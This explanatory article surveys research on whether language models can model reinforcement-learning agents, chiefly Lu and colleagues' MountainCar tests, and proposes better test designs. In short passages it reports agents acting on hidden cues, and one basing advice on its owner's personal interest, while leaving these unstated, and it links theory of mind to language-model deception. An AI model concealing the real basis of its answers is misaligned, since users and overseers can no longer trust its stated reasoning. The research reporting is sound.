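# Testing whether language models form models of other agents across varied reinforcement learning datasets

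## What it means for a language model to model another agent

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot arm, a program playing a video game or a person. To model another agent is to have information about that particular agent that helps predict its behavior in new situations. People constantly model each other, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. It can attempt to model agents too, when researchers give it a written record of an agent's actions and ask what the agent will do next, what it wants or what it believes.

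Many of these records come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. These agents are convenient to study because a researcher can rerun them at will and check what they would have done in other situations. The language model under test is the *evaluated model*, and the agent it has to predict is the *target agent*.

### The MountainCar task

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a loop. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and this repeats until the episode ends. MountainCar, which Andrew Moore introduced in his 1990 doctoral thesis, is a simple example. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the left slope to gain speed on the way down.

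The whole task fits into a few numbers, which Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, the reference page for a standard software version, sets out. The state consists of the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07. There are three actions: push left (0), do nothing (1) and push right (2). The car starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4, and the episode ends when it reaches 0.5 or after 200 steps. Every step brings a reward of −1, so the best agent is simply the fastest one. After each action the state changes like this:

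new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

new position = position + new velocity

If the car is at rest at −0.5 and the agent pushes right, the engine adds 0.001 to the velocity and the slope subtracts about 0.00018, so the car moves to roughly −0.4992. Further up, between about −0.39 and 0.39, gravity pulls the car left harder than the engine can push it right, so the car needs a run-up.

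A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. For example, pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving is a good policy, while always pushing right never gets the car to the flag. A *history* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. Here it is a column of paired small decimals, with a 0, 1 or 2 beside each pair.

The general form of such a task is a Markov decision process. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, ρ₀, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, P(s′|s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, R(s, a) is the reward, ρ₀ is the distribution over starting states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. "Markov" means that the next state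 depends only on the present state and action. In MountainCar, the formula above serves as P, and only the starting position is random.

### Datasets of recorded behaviour

An offline reinforcement learning dataset is a fixed collection of histories. People assemble these datasets so that a new agent can learn from old experience without interacting with the environment, but they can also be used to test an observer. The behaviour in them can come from almost any source. The Farama Foundation's *Announcing Minari*, which introduced a common format for such data, lists humans, suboptimal policies and any sort of control system.

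They also differ greatly in shape. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested language models on histories from several tasks, six of which appear here.

| Task | State variables | Action | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | one of 3 | about 100 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link chain) | 6 | one of 3 | about 100 |
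| LunarLander (land a rocket) | 8 | one of 4 | about 250 |
| Pendulum (balance a pendulum upright) | 3 | 1 continuous number | about 50 |
| FetchPickAndPlace (robot arm moves a block) | 25 | 4 continuous numbers | about 10 |
| FetchSlide (robot arm hits a puck) | 25 | 4 continuous numbers | about 25 |

Whether actions are discrete or continuous affects how to score predictions of them. In the discrete version of Mountain Car, a random guess among the three actions is right about a third of the time. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* has the same car and valley, but the action is any number from −1 to 1. A random guess would almost never match a value like 0.7134 exactly, and it is not obvious how close a guess should be to count as correct.

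The datasets also differ in the quality of the recorded policy. For their simulated walking robots, Fu and colleagues supply data from a random policy, a partly trained policy, the full training log up to that partly trained level, and an equal mix of expert and weaker behaviour. For a simulated hand, they include 25 human demonstrations per task. Some of this data is odd for testing an observer, though all of it is reasonable for training agents. The training log comes from an agent whose policy kept changing, and the equal mix contains two agents, so there may be no single agent whose next action the observer can predict. In the maze datasets, the controller remembers which waypoints it has already reached, so its position alone does not determine its next move, and an observer has to work out what it remembers.

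All the tasks in the table have a single agent. When several agents act at once, the next state depends on what all of them do, so an observer has to predict their actions to predict the environment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which describes software for multi-agent reinforcement learning, gives this as one reason to equip agents with models of each other.

### Behaviour, goals and beliefs

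Knowing what an agent will do, what it wants and what it believes are three different things, and all of them differ from knowing how the environment works. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to watch agents move around small grids and predict their behaviour. Unlike the usual setup, the paper's formalism defines the environment only by its states, actions and transition rule. The reward function, the discount factor and the limits on what can be seen all belong to the agent, along with its policy. Two agents in the same grid can therefore want different objects and see different parts of the grid.

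In MountainCar, a question about behaviour is whether the agent pushes left, right or not at all, and a question about goals is whether it is trying to arrive quickly or, for example, to spare the engine. There is little to ask about its beliefs, because it receives the full state and so can't be mistaken about it. Beliefs become interesting when an agent sees only part of its world. Some of the agents studied by Rabinowitz and colleagues had this limited view and could head for an object that was no longer where they had last seen it.

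Goals and beliefs are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi et al., 2026) simulates pedestrians who choose among 24 places, grouped into six kinds of activity. Every place is open, but some pedestrians believe that certain places are closed. A pedestrian who walks past a café may not want coffee, or she may think the café is shut, and her path looks the same either way. Doering and colleagues note that any finite trace of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states. The best clue in their setting is a change of habit, since a pedestrian who has stopped visiting a place may well believe that it has closed. They can check such inferences only because they set the beliefs themselves. In data from real people, without belief labels, nobody could distinguish a model that infers beliefs from one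 that has learned something correlated with them.

*Dynamics prediction* means predicting how the state changes after an action. In MountainCar, the same action from the same state moves the car in the same way, whichever agent chose it. Lu and colleagues count understanding of both the agent and the dynamics as "agent mental modelling", and ask the evaluated model about actions as well as next and previous states. Including dynamics is reasonable because it is hard to make sense of an agent's behaviour without some grasp of its environment, but a correct answer about the dynamics is no evidence that the model understands the agent. Some questions about the agent's actions can also be answered from the dynamics alone. For example, Lu and colleagues ask which action the agent took, given the states before and after a step, and in MountainCar this can be worked out by rearranging the formula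 for the velocity.

### What a correct prediction can come from

Suppose a MountainCar agent pushes in the direction the car is moving, which is a good strategy, but does nothing when the car is moving left at less than 0.001 per step. The car has been climbing the right slope, with the agent pushing right at every step, and now it stalls and begins to roll back very slowly. Someone who copies the last action will predict another push to the right. Someone who understands the task but hasn't studied this agent will predict a push to the left. Someone who noticed the quirk earlier in the history will correctly predict no push.

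On most other steps all three observers agree, which is the central difficulty in testing for agent models. *Next-action prediction* means naming the action that the target agent takes in a given state. A language model can score well on this task by modeling the agent, by knowing the best move, or by following a pattern in the recent actions, and the score alone does not show which of these it did.

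Knowledge of the task is easier to mistake for knowledge of the agent when the agent is well trained, because task knowledge alone then predicts the agent's actions nearly as well. The prompts that Lu and colleagues wrote include the formula for the car's motion and describe the agent as "optimally trained", so an evaluated model could solve the task and report its own solution.

At the other extreme, Rabinowitz and colleagues built agents whose moves cannot be predicted from their task. Each agent chooses among five moves with fixed probabilities, whatever the grid looks like, so one may nearly always go left and another nearly always up. These probabilities were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces agents with one dominant move when its parameter α is small and agents that mix their moves when α is large. If the distribution treats all five moves alike, then by Bayes' rule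 an observer who has seen an agent make one move should expect the same move again with probability (1 + α)/(1 + 5α). This is about 96% for α = 0.01 but 25% for α = 3, hardly better than the 20% of a random guess. The trained network came close to these ideal predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues call what it learned about agents in general a general theory of mind, and what it learned from watching one agent an agent-specific theory of mind. An *agent model* is the agent-specific part, meaning information about an agent, beyond knowledge of its task, that helps predict what it will do in a new situation.

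For an agent that nearly always goes left, "it will do what it did last time" is a good agent model. So we can't dismiss a pattern in the recent actions as a cheat just by looking at it. We have to test whether it still predicts what the agent does when the agent is in a different place.

A language model can also use general knowledge as a shortcut. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give an example in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and goes out, and Sally then moves it to the bedroom. A language model that expects Anne to look in the kitchen is right, but it may have relied only on the fact that forks are usually in kitchens.

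Asking the evaluated model for its reasons is also a poor way to tell whether it has modeled another agent, because it may leave out a regularity it uses or confidently describe one that doesn't exist. *Beyond the Task* (2026) placed agents built on current models in environments with hidden regularities, such as a shortcut to the room that held the item they were looking for. With the shortcut present, GPT-6.1 Sol entered the correct room first 23 percentage points more often, yet it stated the shortcut in only 7% of episodes. When the shortcut pointed to the wrong room, it still went there 59% of the time, compared with 34% by chance. Gemini 4 Argon mentioned the shortcut more often, but it based its advice on its owner's personal interest without ever naming that interest during the requests. In episodes with no regularity, the agents claimed to have found one between 27% and 67% of the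 time.

### Whether successful prediction is enough

Some researchers think that how a model predicts another agent matters little so long as the predictions are good. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that people understand one another without estimating the activity of each other's neurons. Following Daniel Dennett, they measure an understanding of another agent by how useful it is for prediction and planning. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further, although their main concern is whether models act on their predictions. They argue that a predictor could be optimal without representing the agent's mind, by relying on a variable perfectly correlated with whatever the agent actually considers, and they see no practical loss in that. They would define an ability by the problem it solves and leave the method open. They add that reinforcement learning methods with and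 without an explicit model can express the same behaviours, so no behaviour could require the model.

Hu and colleagues disagree. They distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation that produces them, and want tests aimed at the computation. A lookup table can return correct products without multiplying anything. Similarly, a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to check for self-recognition. Doering and colleagues object on more practical grounds. A predictor with no separate representation of beliefs and desires cannot be used to answer "what if" questions, such as where a pedestrian would go if she thought the café was closed. In their own network, the component that predicts the destination receives estimated preferences, estimated beliefs and the current path, so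 a researcher can overwrite one belief and see what changes. Marking a place as closed lowered the predicted probability that the pedestrian would go there, though not in a simple way.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes models trained on Manhattan taxi rides that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it was full of impossible streets, and performance collapsed once the rides included valid but unlikely detours. Testing predictions on unusual rides was therefore enough to show the map failing in use, although the case seems to favour those who want more than prediction. A model that relies on a variable perfectly correlated with the right one will predict well while the correlation holds, and unusual situations test whether it does. Much of the dispute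 over whether prediction is enough to show that a language model models another agent seems to depend on how unusual the test situations are.

Examining a model's internal activity would help address the remaining worry about situations that nobody thought to test. Van Duijn and colleagues report work on two small language models in which simple classifiers, applied to the models' internal activity, recovered a story character's belief separately from the true state of affairs. Shifting the activity along the same directions changed the models' answers. This is better evidence than a test score, but the method has limits. A powerful classifier may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model, the model may not use the information that a classifier finds, and the method requires access to the model's weights, which mostly confines it to small models. A model may also represent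 a fact without acting on it competently. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied language models acting in text-based grid worlds and found that the models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than their actions reflected.

How much one should demand depends on what the measurement is for. For cooperation, it is probably enough that a model reliably predicts what others will do and uses those predictions. Language models increasingly work with people and other AI agents, and as Riemer and colleagues note, they usually have to adapt from the record of the interaction, without further training. The measurement can also help anticipate what AI systems might do. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) connects the ability to model others with reported cases of deception by language models.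 Deceiving someone on purpose requires some idea of what they believe, so a high score here is a reason for caution.

Lu and colleagues were interested in explaining the behavior of trained agents. Such an agent is usually a network, and inspecting it doesn't reveal why it acts as it does. A language model might explain to people, in ordinary words, what the agent is doing and why. This use is the most demanding because a language model that can identify only the best move will give a wrong explanation whenever the agent makes a mistake, which is when people are most likely to want one.

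## The first test across several reinforcement learning datasets

Lu and colleagues first circulated their study in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2025. They say nobody had previously examined whether language models can build a mental model of a reinforcement learning agent from a record of its behaviour. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and the versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still relevant because anyone who builds a test of this kind will face the same choices.

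### Turning recordings into questions

Lu and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning algorithms to train agents on single tasks, then recorded the agents performing them. They count seven tasks: the six described earlier and FetchPush, in which the robot arm pushes a block across a table. An appendix table lists an eighth, Inverted Double Pendulum, with 11 state variables and one continuous action, but the charts of results omit it.

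The seven tasks provide about 2,000 queries, but these are weaker evidence than 2,000 independent queries would be. Neighbouring steps of an episode are often so similar that a model that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. MountainCar contributes only five episodes, and Acrobot, LunarLander and Pendulum contribute three each. LunarLander's three episodes make up about a third of the steps.

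The procedure goes through each episode one step at a time. At every step, the evaluated model receives the most recent states, actions and rewards, up to a chosen number of steps called the history size, and then a question. At the next step, the history is updated with what the agent actually did, regardless of the model's previous answer. This is a *fixed-history test*, in which every evaluated model receives the same recorded history and the same questions. A model's answers cannot change that history, so an early mistake can't spoil the rest of the episode. But a model that is uncertain about the agent also can't seek out more evidence.

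Each prompt starts with a description of the task, including the possible states and actions, the rule by which the state changes, the reward, the starting state and the condition that ends an episode. Then come the history and one of five questions:

- **Next action.** Given the agent's current state, which action does it take?
- **Last action.** Given the states before and after a step, which action did the agent take in between?
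- **Judging an action.** Given the current state and an action attributed to the agent, is the action right?
- **Next state.** Given a state and an action, how does the state change?
- **Last state.** Given an action and the state that followed it, what was the state before?

The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and a program then extracted the answer from the text. Lu and colleagues did no training of their own because they wanted to test what the models could already do.

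The model doesn't have to predict exact numbers. Lu and colleagues divide the range of a continuous action into ten bins and count a prediction as correct if it falls into the same bin as the agent's action. For states, the model only has to predict whether each variable increases, decreases or stays the same.

### Accuracy on three of the tasks

The following averages come from prompts in which every step of the history had a number. Lu and colleagues don't report GPT-4o's results on these prompts separately.

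| Task | Question | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Next action | 81.5% | 68.6% | 87.1% |
| MountainCar | Next state | 37.4% | 33.7% | 40.7% |
| Acrobot | Next action | 46.4% | 45.0% | 64.7% |
| Acrobot | Next state | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Pendulum | Next action | 17.5% | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| Pendulum | Next state | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.5% |

Lu and colleagues take the MountainCar scores as a sign that language models can use an agent's history to model it, because the scores are well above the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. But the agent often repeats the same push for many steps in a row, so predicting that it will repeat its last action would also beat chance. Lu and colleagues suspect that common knowledge about cars and hills helped in MountainCar, and that the other tasks need more specialised knowledge. No model reached a reasonable accuracy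 on the three robot-arm tasks.

The scores for Acrobot's next state are very low, but an answer apparently counts as correct only if all six state variables are right, so a model could get most of them right and still score close to zero. The Pendulum scores for actions also depend on the answer format, since the models did better when they named a value than when they picked a bin.

The question about the last action is revealing because in MountainCar the formula in the prompt determines the answer. In one recorded stretch, for example, the car is at position −0.40838, and in one step its velocity falls by about 0.00185, from 0.0017447 to −0.0001023. The slope at that position accounts for 0.0025 × cos(3 × −0.40838), or about 0.00085, of the fall. The engine must account for the remaining 0.001, so the agent pushed left. A model that did this calculation every time would almost always be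 right.

Evidently, none of the three models worked out the last action from the physics. Llama 3 70B identified the last action correctly 76.9% of the time, ten points below its accuracy on the next action, even though it now had the information that determines the answer. GPT-3.5 stayed at about 80%, and only Llama 3 8B improved, from 68.6% to 74.0%. The models must have relied on something rougher, such as a general idea of what a sensible driver does or the pattern of recent actions, and they may well have relied on the same thing to predict the next action.

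Lu and colleagues also looked at each state variable separately. In MountainCar, the models judged changes in position better than changes in velocity. One explanation they offer is that variables with a wide range change by larger amounts, which are easier to notice. As support, they report that a straight line relating range to accuracy fits GPT-3.5's MountainCar results with an R² of 1. But MountainCar has only two state variables, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Acrobot is a fairer test because it has six variables, and there the R² for GPT-3.5 is 0.58.

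MountainCar has a simpler explanation. The position goes up when the new velocity is positive and down when it is negative, so a model can usually predict which way the position will change from the sign of the current velocity. To predict whether the velocity will rise, it has to compare the engine's force with the pull of gravity along the slope.

### History length and the wording of the prompt

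If a language model is learning about a particular agent, its predictions should improve as it sees more of that agent's behaviour, at least until there is nothing new to learn. Lu and colleagues found that models predicted actions better with a short history than with none. At around step 40 of a MountainCar episode, for example, GPT-3.5 predicted the wrong action without any history and the right one when given more than one step. But the gains stopped after the first few steps of history, and longer histories sometimes made Llama 3 70B's predictions worse.

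The best history size was often very small. GPT-4o, the strongest model, did best with one step of history in MountainCar, Acrobot and LunarLander, and with two in Pendulum. GPT-3.5 did best with three to five steps. The best size for Llama 3 8B ranged from one step in Pendulum to 20 in Acrobot. Llama 3 70B did best in Acrobot with no history, when it had no information about the agent's behavior and could only use its knowledge of the task.

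These figures are not decisive, since Lu and colleagues chose the best history size across four questions, two of which are about states. History had little effect on those two, as expected, since the prompt already contains the rule for the next state. One step can also be enough to predict a very simple agent. The window always contains the latest steps, which in MountainCar tend to come from one small stretch of the valley, so ten more may add little about what the agent does elsewhere. Still, the published abstract seems generous in saying that language models "show promise in understanding agents with a longer history context". Lu and colleagues also suspect that thousands of recorded episodes would help, but they did not try this.

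In MountainCar, numbering the steps of the history raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the next action from 74.6% to 81.5% and Llama 3 8B's from 59.1% to 68.6%. Lu and colleagues conclude that numbering generally helps. Their averages support this for MountainCar, where 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question improved, but only six of 12 improved in Acrobot and four of 12 in Pendulum.

Removing the task description lowered the models' scores on most questions in both MountainCar and Acrobot, even though the history stayed the same. Removing the formula for the car's motion also lowered their scores. Lu and colleagues find this encouraging because it means a language model does more than fit a curve to columns of numbers. It is also a warning for anyone who wants to measure agent models. The task description contains nothing about this particular agent's habits, so any accuracy it adds comes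 from knowledge of the task.

### Errors in the models' reasoning

Scores alone don't show whether a model could explain an agent to a person, which was the original purpose. Lu and colleagues therefore read the reasoning the models wrote when asked to judge an action, for 50 steps of MountainCar, and sorted the mistakes into six types. One response could contain several. Llama 3 8B made 104 mistakes, Llama 3 70B made 42, GPT-3.5 made 29 and GPT-4o made 9.

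The most common type of error was misunderstanding the task, with 30 cases for Llama 3 8B, 16 for Llama 3 70B, nine for GPT-3.5 and three for GPT-4o. The two Llama models and GPT-3.5 often treated overshooting the flag as a risk, which is impossible because the episode ends as soon as the car reaches the flag. Llama 3 8B often failed to recognise that there was a hill on the left.

Llama 3 8B also made 25 mathematical errors, compared with two each for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B and none for GPT-4o. Many came from ignoring a minus sign. For example, when the car moved from −0.4085 to −0.4104, the model wrote that the car's position was increasing. GPT-3.5 once described the agent as accelerating to the right when its last three actions had all been pushes to the left. Some models also took action 0, which is a push to the left in MountainCar, to mean "do nothing", presumably because zero usually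 means nothing.

Lu and colleagues classify all six of GPT-4o's other errors as missing information, which mostly concerns when to change direction. In one case, the car was moving left very slowly, and GPT-4o suggested that it might be better to start pushing right. Whether that is correct depends on how much speed the car needs at that point to get over the hill. Lu and colleagues consider this a human-like mistake and note that the trained agent occasionally makes it too.

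Better explanations did not always come with better predictions. GPT-3.5 often mentioned that the car has to go left to gather momentum, which Llama 3 70B rarely did and Llama 3 8B never did, yet Llama 3 70B predicted the next action more accurately than GPT-3.5. Mathematical mistakes seldom made the final decision much worse, and GPT-3.5 sometimes argued against an action before choosing it. The written reasoning was therefore not a reliable guide to how these models reached their answers.

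### Whether the models assumed an optimal agent

According to the study, language models expect an agent to act optimally, and this expectation distorts their view of what it really does. If so, they would be poor at explaining an agent's mistakes.

The evidence comes from the same judging question, in which the model saw three steps of history and an action, either the agent's real one or a different one, and voted for or against it. Lu and colleagues graded the votes in two ways. Automatic grading counted a vote as correct if it accepted the agent's real action or rejected a false one. In manual grading, a human reviewer decided whether the vote was correct regardless of what the agent had done. GPT-4o scored 85% under manual grading and 81% under automatic grading, and Llama 3 70B scored 67% and 65%. The other two models scored lower under manual grading than under automatic grading, with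 60% and 67% for GPT-3.5, and 40% and 52% for Llama 3 8B.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger models agreed more with the reviewer than with the agent because they preferred the best action to the agent's action. But over 50 steps, GPT-4o's gap of four points is about two answers, and Llama 3 70B's gap is about one. The difference between the two gradings was also not statistically significant (p = 0.45). Lu and colleagues infer from this that the agent's behaviour was close to optimal or at least acceptable to the reviewer.

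That inference is weak too. The test compared only four pairs of scores, one per model, and the scores were so scattered that the average gap would have had to be about 12 points to reach significance. It was also the wrong test for the hypothesis. If larger models lean towards the best action and smaller ones don't, the gaps should have opposite signs, as they do here, and averaging them hides the pattern. The results leave open whether the bias exists.

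The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem. The standard prompt called the agent "optimally trained", so a model's expectation of optimal behaviour followed from the prompt and can hardly be called a bias from its training.

The judging prompt went further, asking the model to "scrutinize the correctness" of the action and mentioning that it might be flawed or suboptimal. This is different from asking whether the agent would take the action. Under the automatic grading, a model lost a point if it rejected a foolish action that the agent had actually taken, even though the prompt had asked it to judge correctness.

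The prompt stated that the agent "chose to take" the action being judged, even when Lu and colleagues had replaced the agent's real action with a different one. A model that believed the prompt had no reason to doubt that the agent had acted this way, and could judge only whether the action was wise. So the judging scores measure a mixture of knowing the task and guessing when the prompt is false, with perhaps a little knowledge of the agent.

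The next-action question gives better evidence of a bias, because it was about what the agent would do. Near the end of a MountainCar episode, the agent pushes right at every step until it reaches the flag. GPT-3.5 kept predicting more cautious actions, such as pushing left to avoid overshooting, regardless of how much history it was given. It made this error even though pushing right was the best action, the agent's actual action and its recent habit. Lu and colleagues attribute the error to a preference for caution acquired in training.

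GPT-3.5 seems to have predicted the agent's actions using its own mistaken idea of sensible driving. This is more worrying than treating the agent as optimal, because researchers can calculate what an optimal agent would do and correct for that assumption. The pattern recurred across episodes, but Lu and colleagues showed it for only one model and one task. To find out how general it is, researchers could leave out the phrase about optimal training, ask directly what this agent will do, and include agents with known bad habits.

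### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (September 2026), in which Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to explain why trained agents had failed. The agents had either fallen into a hole while crossing a frozen lake or crashed in LunarLander. For LunarLander, each model was given the last 50 steps before the crash.

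The three models produced 546 explanations of 47 failures on the lake and 44 in LunarLander, half from a short prompt and half from a prompt that included the environment's full documentation. GPT-5 then graded the explanations on six qualities, including correctness, which it judged against a human-written explanation. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did substantially better than Llama 3.2. The long prompt lowered the average grades, mostly because the answers became wordy and strayed from the instructions, but it also made GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's explanations somewhat less correct. Only Llama 3.2 had a higher median score for correctness with the documentation. This suggests that a task description, which helped Lu and colleagues' models, may not help stronger models, which probably know these environments already.

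Suntharamoorthy and colleagues checked for this sort of prior knowledge by removing the name LunarLander from the prompt and reversing the order of the state variables. The explanations stayed about as good or improved slightly, so the models were not just reciting what they remembered about a famous environment. The grades call for some caution because GPT-5 graded its own explanations as well as those of the other models, although one of the researchers read all the graded explanations and found the grading mostly reliable. More importantly, a model that can explain why a lander tipped over, for example because it kept firing the wrong engine, may still be unable to predict what that agent would do on its next attempt.

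Other recent work suggests how outdated the 2024 scores are. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) uses tasks in which a model has to act on what others know instead of just describing it. Models released before mid-2025, which would include all four used by Lu and colleagues, failed every task, while more recent ones matched people at modelling what others know. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state in SciWorld, a text-based environment, with 56.8% accuracy, and with 73.1% after seeing three examples. In an online shopping environment, however, models given examples in the prompt reached only the mid-50s in percent accuracy. Researchers have also moved on to harder questions about agents. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked twelve leading models to reconstruct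 an agent's entire policy as a program.

None of these results can replace a rerun, because the tasks and scoring differ too much. A current model would quite likely do the MountainCar arithmetic without trouble and get nearly every last action right. It is much less certain that it would also learn a particular agent's habits. The original test could not have answered that question for any model, because it did not compare two agents with different habits on the same task.

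Lu and colleagues concluded that language models could not yet fully model agents from a history alone, and advised that experts check a model's reasoning before anyone shows it to non-experts. They also warned that their analysis looks mainly at average performance over very different datasets, and that a model's ability may vary between them. In their results, Llama 3 70B predicted the next action better than GPT-3.5 in MountainCar and Acrobot but worse in Pendulum. They called for ways to standardise this type of benchmark, and expected that it might have to change as language models become more intelligent.

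## Choosing the agents and the datasets

Lu and colleagues recorded only agents that had learned to solve their tasks, so a model could predict the agents' actions largely from knowledge of the task. A test of whether a model has learned about a particular agent needs at least two agents that act differently in the same situation, and enough questions about those situations for the difference to show up in the score.

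### States where the agents disagree

When two agents usually act alike, a model can predict their actions well without distinguishing between them. Suppose each agent accounts for half of the questions, and their policies choose the same action in 90% of the states. A model that has learned both policies but doesn't use the agent's identity is right in those 90% of states. In the other 10%, it predicts one agent's action and is right half the time, so its score is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. Identifying the agent correctly every time could add only five percentage points.

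The remedy is to score separately the states where the policies disagree. It is even better to ask about each of these states twice, once after a history from each agent, and give credit only if both answers are right. The table shows what three imaginary models would score, assuming that the middle one makes its mistakes independently.

| Model | All states | Disagreement states | Both answers right |
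|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores which agent it faces | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Identifies the agent 80% of the time | 98% | 80% | 64% |
| Always identifies the agent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model that ignores the agent gives the same answer after both histories, so one answer is always wrong. Tossing a coin between the two actions after each history would get both right a quarter of the time.

Asking about the same state twice also removes the state as a clue to which agent is acting. Agents with different policies end up in different places, so if only a clumsy driver ever stalls halfway up the right slope, a model can recognise that driver from the stall and ignore the history.

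One suitable pair is a MountainCar agent that always pushes in the direction the car is moving and the agent from the earlier example, which does nothing while the car rolls left very slowly. At position −0.4 and velocity −0.0005, the first pushes left and the second does nothing. A researcher who has both policies can run them on this state and compare their actions. Recordings alone are rarely enough, because two recordings of a task with continuous states seldom contain exactly the same state.

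The second agent's history has to show the quirk at least once, or no observer could know about it. The quirk should appear in a different part of the valley from the one in the question. Both histories should end with the same action, because otherwise a model that copies the last action might get both answers right by luck.

Disagreement states are unusual by design, so a score on them doesn't measure how well a model predicts an agent on ordinary steps. It makes sense to publish one score for disagreement states and another for ordinary steps.

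### An early design with families of agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues designed their 2018 study around differences between agents. Each 11 × 11 grid had randomly placed walls and four objects, and an agent could move in four directions or stay put. Some agents moved at random, and the rest belonged to two broader families.

One group of agents consisted of planners. Each planner had its own reward for each object and usually strongly preferred one. It saw the whole grid and calculated the best route. In one experiment, a fifth of the planners received 50 times the usual penalty for each move, so they generally went for the nearest object.

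The other family consisted of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to visit a certain square and then collect a preferred object. Some were blind and had only a memory of their own past actions and rewards. Some saw a 5 × 5 window around themselves but had no memory, and others had both the window and a memory.

The observer network received four complete episodes of a trained agent on other grids, plus the agent's current episode up to a random moment. Its input showed the whole grid, even when the agent could see only part of it, but did not include the agent's type or preference. One part of the network condensed the past episodes into a short list of numbers describing the agent, and another part summarised the current episode. From these, the network predicted the agent's next action, the objects the agent would collect and the squares it would visit later.

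The observer was trained on 120 agents and tested on 120 new ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues made four agents from each trained network by swapping the objects' identities in its input. Each set of 120 therefore came from 30 separately trained networks, and had less variety than 120 such networks would have.

The error in predicting an agent's next move is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the move the agent made. Guessing evenly among five moves gives an error of 1.61. The typical probabilities below are converted from these errors.

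| Information about the agent | Error | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 33% |
| Past episodes and current episode | 0.73 | 48% |
| The same, but with another agent's past episodes | 1.69 | 18% |

More than half of the improvement over guessing required no information about the individual agent. For example, all the planners moved away from corners, and all of them took an object if it was the only one within reach. Someone who saw only the 48% could easily have credited all of it to knowledge of individual agents.

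The last row is the best evidence that the observer used its information about each agent, because it did worse than a uniform guess when given information about the wrong agent. Researchers can run the same check on a language model by keeping the question the same, swapping in another agent's history and seeing whether the answer changes.

After watching a planner walk a long way to an orange object, the observer predicted that the planner would go for the orange object again from anywhere on a new grid. If the planner had gone to the nearest object, the observer mostly predicted that it would choose the nearest one again. The observer also sorted the agents without memory into two groups that Rabinowitz and colleagues hadn't known about, one following walls by the left-hand rule and the other by the right-hand rule. So agents of the same design, trained on the same task, can develop different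 habits.

Some differences between agents do not appear in their behaviour. The blind agents, for example, could not show a preference for an object through their actions, and the observer did not infer one. A question about what a blind agent prefers would have no fair answer, so a test builder should check that each trait tested affects the recorded behaviour.

These results don't show how well a language model would perform. The observer was trained on agents from the same families it later encountered, and in the experiments with random agents it predicted familiar families better than unfamiliar ones. A language model's expectations come from text instead, and may fit artificial agents poorly.

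### Recordings at several skill levels

Using existing datasets saves the work of training whole families of agents. Fu and colleagues recorded the same simulated robots at different skill levels, and researchers still use these recordings. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes the partly trained "medium" policy as reaching about a third of the expert's performance. A test could treat the medium and expert policies as two target agents in one environment. Knowing how to walk well would not be enough to predict the medium agent, because it makes mistakes.

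If the agents differ only in skill, a model could pass the test by sorting them into good and bad without learning anything else about them. The test therefore also needs several agents of about equal skill, such as networks that started training from different random weights, so that the model has to learn their habits to tell them apart.

Why an agent is weak also matters. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a "noisy" dataset, in which an expert chooses its action at random 20% of the time. In a task with three actions, this agent takes the expert's action about 87% of the time (80% plus a third of 20%), and nobody can predict when it will do something else. The noise lowers everyone's score without giving the observer anything to learn. A partly trained network is more useful because it can make the same mistake every time it reaches the same state.

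Researchers need to sort mixed recordings and training logs first, because these contain no single agent to predict. They can still use a training run by saving the agent at a few points and treating each copy as a separate agent.

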